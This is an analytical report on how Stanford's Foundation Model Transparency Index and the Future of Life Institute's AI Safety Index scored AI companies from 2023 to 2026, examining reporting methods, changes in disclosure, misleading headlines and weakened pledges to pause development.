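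To test the second explanation, Wan and colleagues looked at six indicators that a company can meet only by publishing something anyone could find, such as the model's code, its terms of use or a log of changes. Companies that prepared reports met 4.6 of these on average, and the others met 3.5. The researchers are unlikely to have missed such items, so the difference suggests that the companies without reports really were less open.

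These figures allow a rough estimate of how much the reporting method matters. The difference is 18 percentage points on the six indicators and 29 in total scores. If the 18 points reflect how open the companies are, the other 11 come from who wrote the report. Adding 11 points to each of the six compiled scores would raise the overall average from 41 to about 46. This estimate rests on only six indicators, and it could easily be too high, because a company that is somewhat guarded about its terms of use might be far more guarded about its training data.

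The researchers probably searched more thoroughly than in 2023, because they also used an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, to look through company websites and documents for evidence on every indicator. For the average company, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 indicators and missed information that they had found on eight. It was best at finding downstream information, which tends to be scattered over many pages, and worse at finding upstream information, which usually requires reading a few technical documents closely. The agent also returned irrelevant material, so people checked everything it found and decided all the scores.

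The researchers searched without such help for the first edition, in 2023, which affects comparisons with it. If people working alone overlook something on 13 indicators per company, some of the low scores that year probably reflect incomplete searches, as critics said at the time. Not every overlooked document would have earned a point, but companies probably lost a few points each this way.

A company's score can depend heavily on its own report. Mistral's fell from 55 to 18, and the company lost all 15 of its upstream points. In 2024 it had apparently earned seven of those points by stating only that it used no data workers from outside the company. In 2025 it prepared no report where it could repeat that statement, and the researchers had also merged most of the questions about data workers into fewer indicators. Mistral had also replaced its open-weight flagship with a closed model,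 so the reporting method does not explain the whole loss.

The researchers also compiled Anthropic's report, but Anthropic scored 46, the fourth-highest total. It discussed the draft with them at length, and Wan and colleagues say it is unclear whether the company put more or less effort into transparency than the year before. Declining to write a report therefore does not always mean that a company is withdrawing.

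### Whether companies disclosed less

Six companies have appeared in every edition: AI21 Labs, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. All six gained points in 2024 and lost points in 2025. If each company's score had been equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, the chance of all six falling would have been 1 in 64. Something probably affected all of them.

The fall could have come from a change in the industry, such as stronger competition or more lawsuits over training data. It could equally have come from changes in how the index was measured. In 2024 all six companies began to answer the questions themselves, which tends to raise scores. In 2025 all six faced new questions, some harder, which may have lowered scores. These two changes would produce a rise followed by a fall even if the companies' openness had stayed the same.

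IBM and Writer also answered the new questions, and their scores rose by 31 and 16 points, so the questions alone do not explain the fall in the average. The new questions may have widened the gap between companies willing to work through the whole list and those that weren't.

Subjects whose indicators changed little provide better evidence of a real decline. On computing power, for example, companies earned 51% of the available points in 2024 and 26% in 2025. Wan and colleagues describe these indicators as largely the same, although they now distinguish more clearly between the final training run and earlier experiments. The nine returning companies earned only 30% in 2025, so the newcomers are not the main reason for the drop. BigCode's departure explains a little of it, because BigCode had earned at least six of the seven points in 2024, and the departure of other companies may explain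 more.

Only IBM and Writer now disclose how much computation their final training run used. In 2024, six companies disclosed their total computation for the first time. About half of the companies scored in 2025 described the stages of training and the purpose of each. Wan and colleagues say this is also fewer than in earlier editions.

Companies' scores for usage policies rose from 57% of the points in 2024 to 69% in 2025, while their scores for rules on model behaviour fell only slightly, from 69% to 67%. The researchers had replaced some of these indicators, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but they suggest that companies became more guarded about how they build models than about how people may use them.

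Wan and colleagues' closest comparison covers the nine unchanged indicators and the companies they had scored more than once. They give five examples of companies disclosing less than before. OpenAI, for instance, named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. A change in an indicator's wording cannot explain an omission like this.

The examples show that some companies disclosed less, but not how common this was. Nine companies and nine indicators make 81 pairs of answers, and Wan and colleagues do not report how many of these got better, got worse or stayed the same. The companies did not retract anything. What OpenAI published about GPT-4 is still public, but it did not publish the same fact about its newer model, o3. This still leaves users of the current model with less information, and it suggests that the earlier disclosure had not become a routine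 part of the company's documentation.

Lower participation is also evidence of a decline, and it does not depend on the choice of indicators. Four companies that had answered 100 questions in 2024 did not do so in 2025, although at least two of them, Anthropic and Mistral, still had important models to describe. Publishing their 2024 scores was evidently not enough to keep them involved, and it may have discouraged some, though there is no evidence either way.

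In the weeks after the first scoring, however, companies updated about 19 answers each and raised their scores by 9.71 points on average, so about half of the updates earned a point. AI21 Labs gained the most, 19 points.

The average gain of 9.71 points probably covers only the seven companies that prepared reports. Scores change by whole points, and no whole number divided by 13 gives 9.71, but 68 points divided among seven companies does. If so, the seven averaged about 44 before they responded and 54 afterwards. If the researchers had published the provisional scores, the fall would have looked considerably worse.

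Companies that spent weeks improving their answers were probably not determined to reveal less. Wan and colleagues also credit the index with new disclosures about how companies protect their models from theft, a subject on which eight of the 13 companies earned the point. Scoring could evidently still lead participating companies to disclose more. But some of the gain must come from clearing up misunderstandings about unfamiliar questions, and there is no comparable figure for 2024.

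The evidence suggests a modest overall decline in what companies disclosed about their newest models, mainly about how they built them. A few companies disclosed much less, and two disclosed much more. The scores don't show that a typical company's openness fell by anything close to 17 points.

### How the fall was reported

Wan and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that different indicators, companies, reporting methods and flagship models may have contributed to the lower average, and they compare the nine returning companies separately to remove one source of variation. On the index's website, Bommasani and colleagues add that not all companies became less transparent and that the average was still four points higher than in 2023. But far more people will read the paper's abstract than its section on trends, and in the abstract Wan and colleagues write that the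 progress of 2024 "has deteriorated".

The caveats were shorter when four members of the team announced the results in *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which houses the index. They say that the indicators had changed and ask readers to keep this in mind, but then describe the lower scores of Meta and Mistral as decreases in transparency. They do not mention that Mistral had prepared its own report in one year and not in the other.

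Stanford's news service republished the article as *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025). The new summary at the top calls the result "a significant decline from last year", but the article doesn't mention the new criteria until well into the text.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a widely used annual survey of the field published a few months later, omits the caveat and lists "AI companies grew less transparent this year" among its main findings. It gives the three averages in a row without mentioning that the indicators, the companies and the reporting methods had changed. It notes that companies publishing transparency reports tend to score higher, but doesn't connect this with the fall in the average.

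Other organisations repeated the claim. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* cites the two averages as evidence that disclosure has declined overall. The United Nations University writes that transparency is "backsliding" after improving for two consecutive years, but the average had risen only once, between the first edition and the second.

Sources differ on the size of the fall because they report different averages for 2025. The index's website rounds the average of 40.69 to 41, but the paper's abstract and most of the coverage give 40. One passage in the paper lists scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta, instead of the final 46 and 31. With those lower scores the average would be 40.2, so the 40 may be left over from an earlier draft.

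An index is supposed to work partly through companies' reputations, but a headline about industry-wide decline puts little pressure on any one company and gives no credit to the two that improved. It could also mislead a lawmaker who wants to know whether voluntary disclosure is failing. Low disclosure of training data and computing power is a stronger argument for regulation than the fall in the average, because it does not depend on comparing two different tests.

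Stanford had not published a 2026 edition by early December 2026. That is not a long delay for the index, since 19 months passed between the second and third editions, and the third took the team a year to produce. In their paper on the 2025 edition, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, Wan and colleagues refer to a 2026 edition and expect it to show more disclosure about training data because of new European rules. If the team keeps the 2025 indicators, the next edition will be the first since 2024 that can be compared with the previous one on the same questions. Separate results for companies that prepared their own reports in both years would make the comparison more informative.

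## Why some companies disclosed more and others less

The indicators changed in the same way for all nine companies that Stanford scored in both 2024 and 2025, but some companies' scores rose and others fell. A dash in the table means that the researchers did not score that company in 2023.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 |
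| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 |

IBM's and Meta's scores were four points apart in 2024 and 64 points apart in 2025. Wan and colleagues report that IBM gained points in all three parts of the index, while Meta lost points in all three. The company Writer gained 16 points, 11 of them in the downstream part. Among the six companies scored in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025. AI21 Labs' score fell in 2025 but was still 41 points higher than in 2023.

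### What companies stopped disclosing

Wan and colleagues give examples of what companies disclosed about their flagship models on the same subjects in 2024 and 2025.

| Company | Subject | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | Size of training data | 1.2 trillion tokens | Nothing |
| AI21 Labs | Training computation | 6 × 10²³ operations | Nothing |
| OpenAI | Computing provider | Microsoft Azure | Nothing |
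| OpenAI | Enforcement of usage policy | Human reviewers and automated checks, leading to warnings, suspensions and bans | The model can refuse some requests for images |
| Meta | Training hardware | 16,000 Nvidia A100 chips | 7.38 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, without the number of chips |
| Meta | Rules for model behaviour | Three categories of risky content | Nothing |
| Mistral | Model weights | Open | Closed |

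AI21 Labs left out some of the most basic facts about its new model, Jamba 1.6. It gave no figures for environmental effects and pointed instead to its cloud providers' sustainability programmes. It also became vaguer about hardware, though it lost no points for this. In 2024 it gave exact numbers for two kinds of chip, and in 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors of three kinds.

OpenAI's 2024 answer on how it enforces its policy came from the system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's risks and safeguards. The system card for its newer model, o3, has much less about enforcement. OpenAI may still enforce its policy in the same way, but readers can't tell from the newer system card.

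Meta lost the point on hardware because it reported total chip-hours, and the indicator requires the number of chips. Its answer is not clearly worse than before, since chip-hours let a reader estimate how much computation and energy the training took, which the number of chips alone does not.

Meta's lack of a technical report on Llama 4 matters more. Its long 2023 paper on Llama 2 had supplied its 2024 answer on model behaviour. Meta also stopped disclosing its instructions to data workers, the stages of training and the purpose of each stage. A technical report covers many subjects, so a company that doesn't write one can lose points throughout the index.

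### Whether business customers explain the difference

Companies that buy a model to build into their own products take on some of its risks, so they have a reason to ask how the developer made and tested it. Wan and colleagues suggest that this gives developers selling to businesses a stronger incentive to disclose. They classify companies by whether they offer a mobile app to consumers, a programming interface through which other software can use the model, or both. AI21 Labs, Amazon, IBM and Writer, which offer only the interface, averaged 68 points in 2025, while the other nine companies averaged about 29.

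Part of this gap reflects who wrote the reports. All four business-focused companies prepared their own, but only three of the other nine did. Those three (Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged 36 points, so a gap of 32 points remains even among companies that wrote their own reports. Amazon is an exception, as it scored slightly less than Google.

Having business customers also doesn't readily explain why scores changed. Among the nine returning companies, the four that sell to businesses led the other five by about seven points in 2024 and by 34 in 2025. Those four already had business customers in 2024, so unless the customers became much more demanding within a year, something else widened the gap.

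The new indicators probably contributed to the differences between companies. Several cover how people use a model, and IBM earned points on three of them by explaining that it has no access to outside usage data. OpenAI can't give that answer because it runs its own chatbot. IBM earned 80% of the points for usage data and Writer earned 100%, compared with an average of 25% for all 13 companies.

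The most open companies may also have less to protect. IBM estimated that its model cost $10 million to build, and Writer put its own at $7–8 million. Wan and colleagues note that developers disclose the least about computation for the models that used the most of it, by outside estimates. IBM and Writer may be open because their customers want documentation, because their models are small, or both. The scores can't show which, because no company in the index, except possibly Amazon, both builds very large models and sells only to businesses.

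### Lawsuits, trade secrets and security

Copyright lawsuits give companies a reason to withhold information about their training data. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case. That year, eight of the 13 companies earned none of the five points for describing the size and contents of their training data or making it available. IBM may have less reason to worry about such lawsuits. According to IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI*, the company avoided copyrighted material, filtered out pirated content and promised to protect customers on its own platform against copyright claims.

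But lawsuits don't explain most of the lost disclosures. The number of tokens in a dataset reveals almost nothing about whose work it contains, and AI21 Labs withheld that number while earning 11 of the 12 points for explaining how it acquired its data. Lawsuits over training data also don't explain why OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, or why Meta's score fell most in the part of the index about the model itself.

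Companies that withhold information emphasise the need to protect trade secrets. Anthropic gave the same answer on 27 indicators, saying that the information was proprietary and was being withheld "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". Outsiders can't assess this claim because Anthropic didn't explain how any particular fact would help a competitor.

Google gave more specific reasons. It argued that details of its training data could help attackers corrupt that data, and that the cost of its models was confidential. It wrote that figures for computation "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" when combined with the number of parameters, the architecture and a summary of the data. It added that these figures could also help attackers reverse-engineer the model.

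This is a reasonable argument against publishing all of those details together. It is less convincing against publishing the total computation. Google earned no points for basic information about its model or for the properties of its data, so competitors would have had few official figures to combine with the total.

Google also said that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects. That makes it hard to compare companies, but a company can still publish an estimate. IBM made a rough one that anyone can check. It multiplied the hours its chips ran by the power each chip draws and added an allowance for the rest of the data centre.

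Neither Google nor Anthropic keeps everything about security secret. Wan and colleagues note that both companies earned the point for describing how they prevent theft of their models.

Secrecy probably explains much of the low scores on how companies build large models, but it doesn't explain some of the smaller omissions well. For example, some companies didn't name their computing provider, although nine of the 13 did and OpenAI had named Microsoft the year before. Wan and colleagues connect these losses in disclosure with the field's change from a research discipline into a commercial market. But IBM and Writer, which disclosed more, are commercial companies too, so competition evidently affects companies differently depending on what they sell.

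### New models and staff time

The change of flagship models in 2025 may have lowered some companies' scores more than others'. AI21 Labs, Meta and OpenAI had entered the same models in 2023 and 2024, and they lost an average of 17 points in 2025. Amazon, Anthropic and Google had already changed models in 2024, and they lost an average of four points in 2025.

This comparison covers only six companies, but it suggests that the 2024 scores for Meta and OpenAI were out of date because they relied on documents from 2023. Both companies may have begun to publish less about new models well before the 2025 edition, when the researchers first scored one of those models. This explanation fits AI21 Labs less well, because the company wrote much of its documentation for the 2024 index.

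Whether a company's model had open or closed weights explains less of the difference in disclosure. Mistral lost 37 points after switching to a closed model, but Meta lost 29 with an open-weight model, and AI21 Labs lost nine after switching from a closed model to an open one. Writer gained 16 points with a closed model.

The gains from revising answers suggest that a company's score also depends on how much work its staff put into the report. Low effort is a less plausible explanation for the gaps in Google's and Amazon's disclosures, because their staff considered the questions and declined to answer, stating that the companies do not publicly disclose the information on 30 and 33 indicators respectively.

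The number of people involved doesn't seem to matter much either. Wan and colleagues thank seven people at Google for engaging with the project, four at IBM, two at AI21 Labs, and six at Mistral, which did not prepare a report. This is a crude measure of effort, but it suggests that high scores depend more on what staff are allowed to publish than on how many work on the report.

### Why the largest companies scored in the middle

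The five members of the Frontier Model Forum in the index (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI) scored between 31 and 46 points. Because these scores were clustered, Wan and colleagues suggested that large companies gain little from a high rank. A company with a leading model can attract customers through the model's abilities, so a better transparency score might not add much to its sales.

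The scores offer only limited support for the idea that companies aim for about the same level of disclosure as their competitors. The five companies' scores ranged from 12 to 54 in 2023, 41 to 60 in 2024, and 31 to 46 in 2025. This narrowing is consistent with the idea, but nearly all of it comes from Amazon's score of 12 in 2023, when the researchers had to find its documents themselves. Without Amazon, the gap between the highest and lowest scores was 18 points in 2023 and 15 in 2025.

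Some of the companies' disclosures are also very similar. OpenAI earned 35 points, and Anthropic earned 33 of those plus 13 others. Amazon and Google had the same result on 82 of the 100 indicators. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Companies that build similar products and face similar legal risks might give similar answers without coordinating. Meta also belongs to the forum, but it matched each of the four companies above on fewer than 70 indicators.

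The five companies disclosed less than the others about how they build models and slightly more about their policies for using them. Large companies can afford staff to write such policies, and publishing them reveals little to competitors. This alone could put the five in the middle of the ranking, even if none of them paid attention to its rank.

A low rank may hurt a company, but that risk has not persuaded every prominent company to cooperate. Mistral and xAI scored 18 and 14, and neither prepared a report. Microsoft, another member of the forum, declined to take part and received no score. Declining may therefore be an easier way to avoid a low rank than disclosing more, unless the researchers score the company anyway.

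### IBM's record score

IBM's answers are the best evidence that the index influences companies. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* shows that IBM followed the format of the researchers' sample answers and reused some of their wording. One sample answer explains that contracts prevent a company from disclosing what it pays two data suppliers. IBM gave the same explanation in nearly the same words, inserting the name of its own supplier, Webhose.

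IBM also disclosed a lot of substantive information. It reported training a model with 8 billion parameters on 768 Nvidia H100 chips, using 832,102 chip-hours, 5.66 × 10²³ operations and 757 megawatt-hours of energy. It named four suppliers of licensed data, which no other company did, and broke down the model's cost into data processing, experiments and the stages of training.

Most of these figures are consistent with one another. IBM stated how many operations a chip performs in an hour and how much power it draws, and multiplying these by the number of chip-hours gives the totals in the report. The stated training time is harder to reconcile, because 768 chips running continuously for 120 days would have used 2.2 million chip-hours, well over twice IBM's figure. The chips may have been idle or used for other models for part of that time.

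The sample answers seem to have made some of IBM's disclosures more useful. Stanford CRFM's *IBM* (2024), the company's report for the previous edition, gives training computation as "120+120 TFLOPs". A teraflop is a trillion operations, and the figure appears to add two processing speeds. As a total for the training run, it would be too small by a factor of about a billion, but the scorers awarded the point. The 2025 sample answer gave a total in the right units and cited a method, and IBM then supplied both.

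Other points were easier to earn. IBM earned about 16 of its 95 points by stating that it doesn't do something, lacks the information or can't share it. Some of these answers are useful, since customers may want to know, for instance, that IBM does not train its models on their prompts. Without these points, IBM would still have scored about 79, more than any other company.

A few of IBM's points are doubtful. Wan and colleagues count IBM among three companies that published evaluations of how well their safeguards work, but IBM said it had no comparison to report because it had not measured the model's risks before adding the safeguards. IBM also entered Granite 3.3 as its flagship, but many of its figures describe Granite 3.0. Those figures may be a fair substitute if 3.3 is mostly an update of 3.0, but IBM's totals don't show what the update itself required.

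IBM earned three more points by stating that it had acquired no new data from people. But IBM Research describes working with two companies, DataForce and Defined.ai, to collect such data. Some of it went into add-on components and tests, so both accounts may be true. If any of it went into the flagship model, IBM should also have disclosed the workers' pay, location and instructions.

IBM attributes its openness to ethical and business reasons, not to the index. Staff quoted by IBM Research say transparency was a guiding principle from the start. Heiko Ludwig, who manages the data platforms for Granite, describes the company's pitch to customers as "Here is how the sausage is made". The 2024 report supports this account, since IBM had already published the size of its training data, its hardware, its energy use and its carbon emissions in a technical report before the researchers asked for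 them.

The index therefore did not make a secretive company open, but it probably led IBM to disclose more. Companies seldom publish an organisation chart with the share of staff in each team, or a breakdown of computing power by task, but IBM provided both in the form the researchers requested. IBM also said it would measure how far the training data for its next models, Granite 4, overlapped with the tests used to evaluate them. No company earned the index's point for this in 2025.

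A high score has also been more useful to IBM than to most companies. In 2024, a sponsored GovTech article, *IBM’s Granite Model is One of the Most Transparent LLMs*, promoted IBM's perfect marks in several categories. IBM later cited a top-five rank when it announced that an outside auditor had certified how it manages AI. IBM Research announced that IBM had ranked first on 9 December 2025, the day the results came out, and IBM has since used the record score to promote Granite to businesses. IBM gained the reputational reward that the index's creators hoped for, but it already used openness as a selling point.

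Some of IBM's disclosures go beyond the index. IBM Research's *Toward a transparent supply chain for AI* describes the release of information about the Granite 4.0 models and their data in a format that software can read. Businesses can use it to compare models and check them against their own policies. IBM seems to have been both trying to score well on the index and disclosing information that its customers could use.

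### Promises of openness in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic earned no points for disclosure about computing power in 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company wanted to "be extremely transparent", and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that "the public deserves to know what is going on".

In *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Hannah Ritchie (2026) of the statistics website Our World in Data quotes both men and proposes that companies start by publishing the amount of computation used to train each model. She found no leading model whose developer had directly reported this figure. The research group Epoch AI estimates it for some models, but the estimates can be wrong by a factor of up to 30. Almost all the leading models of the past year have no estimate.

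Ritchie's main argument is about how fast AI might advance. If progress comes mostly from using more computation, the time it takes to build chip factories, data centres and power lines will limit it, but if it comes mostly from better methods, it could be much faster. Outsiders can't tell how much each contributes without knowing how much computation companies use.

Companies could object, as Google did in 2025, that the figure would help their competitors. They would find it harder to argue that producing it takes too much work. Ritchie says companies already have to know it for their reports to regulators and could publish it the same day.

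## The Future of Life Institute's safety grades, 2024 to 2026

A developer can score well on Stanford's index even if the practices it discloses are poor. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, asks experts to judge the practices themselves. Its AI Safety Index grades companies from A+ to F in six areas, only one of which is about sharing information. The institute has published four editions, the first in December 2024 and the latest in July 2026.

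Like Stanford's researchers, the Future of Life Institute hopes to influence companies through their reputations. Its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) says that competition often rewards profit over safety, and that the institute wants to offset this by "creating reputational pressure to meet higher standards". Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who graded companies for the first edition, said in a comment published with the institute's *AI Safety Index* (2024) that such projects can highlight good practices and encourage competitors to adopt them.

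### How reviewers grade a company

Seven reviewers graded nine companies for the latest edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), using evidence on 37 indicators. Each indicator is a topic on which the institute collects evidence for the reviewers and, unlike Stanford's indicators, carries no points of its own.

Six indicators cover how a company assesses its models' risks, and nine cover current harms, including models' results on safety tests. Four cover the company's safety framework, a document that sets out which dangerous abilities the company will look for in its models and what it will do if it finds them. Another four cover "existential safety", which includes plans for keeping control of AI systems that match or exceed human abilities. Four cover governance, mostly the treatment of whistleblowers, and the remaining ten cover information sharing.

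The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, interviews with executives, test results and news reports. In April they emailed the companies a survey of 35 questions. Nearly half were about whistleblowing, and the rest covered outside testing, companies' internal use of their own models and general safety practices. SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management, shared its evidence on safety frameworks.

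Staff then sorted the evidence into grading sheets and added summaries of the relevant Chinese, European and American rules. Reviewers read the sheets in their fields and gave each company one letter grade per area. A written scale describes each letter. In 2024, a C for risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant that the company had not seriously engaged. Reviewers decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute converts the letters into numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, averages them within each area and then averages the six area scores.

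Information sharing determines one-sixth of the overall grade, and that part covers more than disclosure. Companies get credit for publishing their system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message), but also for signing the EU's code of practice on AI and for supporting safety laws. In 2024 xAI had the highest score for transparency and a zero for risk assessment. It had answered the survey and backed a proposed California safety law, but it had published no substantive tests of its model.

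Secrecy can lower the other five grades too, because reviewers can't give credit for practices they don't know about. The institute acknowledges that this makes it hard to distinguish poor transparency from poor safety.

### The grades since 2024

The table gives each company's overall grade, with its score in brackets. The averages are calculated from the published scores.

| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
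|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C (2.13) | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ (1.32) | C (2.10) | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ (1.55) | C− (1.76) | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F (0.65) | D (1.06) | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D (1.11) | F (0.62) | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− (0.75) | D (1.23) | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
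| DeepSeek | – | F (0.37) | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
| **Average, all companies** | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| **Average, six companies graded every time** | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| **Indicators** | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| **Reviewers** | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Small changes in these scores mean very little. If three reviewers grade an area, one of them can lower a company's overall score by 0.06 by giving a C instead of a B. OpenAI fell from C+ to C in 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03 points, which took it across the boundary at 2.3. The institute's report lists OpenAI's grade as C in the scorecard and C+ in the text.

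The six companies graded in every edition improved by about half a point during the first year. About two-thirds of that gain came between the first two editions, when the institute also cut its indicators from 42 to 33, two of the seven original reviewers, including Bengio, left, and one new reviewer joined. These changes make it hard to tell how much of the early improvement was real. The institute has kept most of its indicators since then, but in 2026 it added two on current harms, one covering companies' responses to major safety incidents and the other covering military uses of AI.

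The average for all companies fell by 0.28 points in 2026. Adding Mistral accounts for 0.12 points of the drop, a composition effect like the one in Stanford's 2025 edition. Most of the rest comes from lower scores for DeepSeek, xAI and Z.ai.

DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points in December 2025 and fell by 0.55 points seven months later. A change in method may partly explain the rise. The Future of Life Institute gave reviewers for the December edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2025) a summary of Chinese regulation for the first time, so that they would not judge Chinese companies by American and British habits of voluntary disclosure. Yi Zeng, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, also joined the panel. DeepSeek's and Z.ai's scores then rose more than any other company's.

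But reviewers had the same kind of summary in 2026, and Zeng was still on the panel, so neither explains why DeepSeek's score fell again. It may have fallen because reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. When a company publishes almost nothing, its grade depends heavily on which view a reviewer takes.

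Meta rose from sixth place to fourth in 2026, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Meta's score improved, but it would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai had dropped below that. xAI's score fell by much more than Meta's rose, and roughly a third of the drop came from information sharing, where xAI went from a C to a D. xAI also stopped answering the survey in that edition.

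### What companies did after criticism

The survey is the clearest record of companies changing their behaviour. Only xAI and Zhipu AI answered the questions for the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to information already public, and OpenAI declined to support the project. The institute announced that companies that did not engage would lose one grade step for transparency.

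OpenAI joined xAI and Zhipu AI in answering the second survey, whose results the Future of Life Institute (2025) published in July 2025. Anthropic and Google DeepMind first answered for the December edition. In 2026 Meta answered for the first time, but xAI, which had answered the first three surveys, did not. The number of participating companies therefore rose from two to three to five, then stayed at five in 2026, when the institute graded one more company than in December.

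In the institute's press release for the December 2025 edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) writes that five leading companies participated "for the first time". This is misleading because, although no earlier edition had answers from as many as five companies, only Anthropic and Google DeepMind were new.

Max Tegmark, the institute's president, sees the responses as a sign of influence. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) reports his view that the industry has begun to take the index more seriously. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* quotes him in 2026 as saying that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at companies. Neither article quotes a company on why it answered.

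Companies had other reasons to take part. The institute made the survey less work by cutting it from 85 questions in 2024 to 34 in 2025. Answering also counts as an indicator, so a company can improve its information-sharing grade just by responding. Meta is the best example of a company doing what the institute had asked. In December 2025 the institute advised it to complete the survey, and by the next edition it had. But reviewers also noticed that Meta's attitude to AI risks had changed after a leadership reshuffle, which may explain its response better than the advice does.

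Whistleblowing policies changed more slowly. In the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), OpenAI was the only company that had published its full policy. It did so after journalists revealed that it restricted what staff could say about the company, so the publication can't be credited to the index. The institute advised Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish theirs in full too.

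By that November, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared details of their policies, and Anthropic had promised to publish its own. By June 2026, Anthropic had done so, while Google DeepMind and Meta had given some details in the survey or published related documents, but not their full policies. The institute found no published policy at xAI. One of the four companies it had advised had followed the advice completely within a year.

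The details in the survey are probably a direct result of the index, because companies wrote them in answer to the institute's questions. It is less certain that the index prompted Anthropic's publication. The timing fits, but California had also just passed a law requiring developers of the most advanced models to disclose safety information.

A published policy doesn't guarantee good treatment. In 2026 reviewers judged the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud inconsistent with their policies. They criticised Meta most sharply, for enforcing an agreement that forbade criticism of the company.

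Safety frameworks are weaker evidence of the index's influence. In December 2024 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published one. Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from F to D+ by July 2025, which suggests that it published its framework in between. xAI had a draft by July and a finished version by November, after the institute advised it to improve the draft. But both companies had already promised frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, months before the institute graded anyone. The institute itself links the fuller frameworks of 2026 to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

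The institute told Z.ai and DeepSeek in July 2025 to publish a safety framework and repeated the advice in December, but found in 2026 that neither had done so. It had also asked every company for a concrete plan to control AI systems that surpass human abilities, but a year later the best grade for existential safety was still only a D+.

Praise doesn't seem to have influenced companies any more reliably than criticism. In July 2025 the institute credited Anthropic with running the only human-participant trials of whether AI could help people cause biological harm, and praised it for not training its models on users' data. By December Anthropic's latest assessment included no such trial, and the company had moved towards training on users' conversations by default. Its overall score still rose slightly. In 2026 no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute examined.

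It is hard to say what would have happened without the grades, because there is no proper comparison group. The nearest equivalent is Mistral, which the institute had not graded before 2026. Mistral had no safety framework and did not answer the survey, but the same was true of DeepSeek after two earlier rounds of grades and of Alibaba Cloud after one, so Mistral's record is not clear evidence that grading makes a difference.

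### Weaker pledges to pause

Some safety frameworks include a promise to pause development if a model becomes too dangerous for the company's safeguards. In 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that four companies had weakened or abandoned such promises. The table shows these changes alongside the companies' grades for their frameworks and for information sharing in December 2025 and July 2026.

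| Company | Change to its pledge | Framework grade | Information sharing grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Replaced a promise to pause on its own with one to consider pausing, depending on competitors | C+ to B− | A− to B+ |
| OpenAI | Left room to adjust its requirements according to what competitors do | C+ to C+ | B to B− |
| Google DeepMind | Effectively abandoned its earlier commitments to pause | C+ to C | C to B− |
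| Meta | Retreated from its commitments to pause | D+ to C− | D− to D+ |

The framework grades for Anthropic and Meta rose even though both had weakened their pledges. This was possible because reviewers also consider how fully a framework identifies risks, defines danger levels and assigns responsibility. They called Anthropic's framework the most detailed and credited it for outside reviews of its risk reports. They praised Meta for describing in more detail how someone might misuse its models.

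Google DeepMind is an even clearer example of a company disclosing more while committing to less. Its grade for information sharing rose from C to B−. Its updated framework covers more dangers, such as models that manipulate people, but gives less assurance that the company will stop if those dangers appear.

Suppose one company publishes a single page promising to halt development if its model can help an amateur make a biological weapon. Another publishes 50 pages of test results and says that, if its model passes this threshold, it will consider what its competitors are doing before deciding whether to halt. The longer document is much more informative and would earn more points on an index that counted disclosures, but it leaves the company free to continue development.

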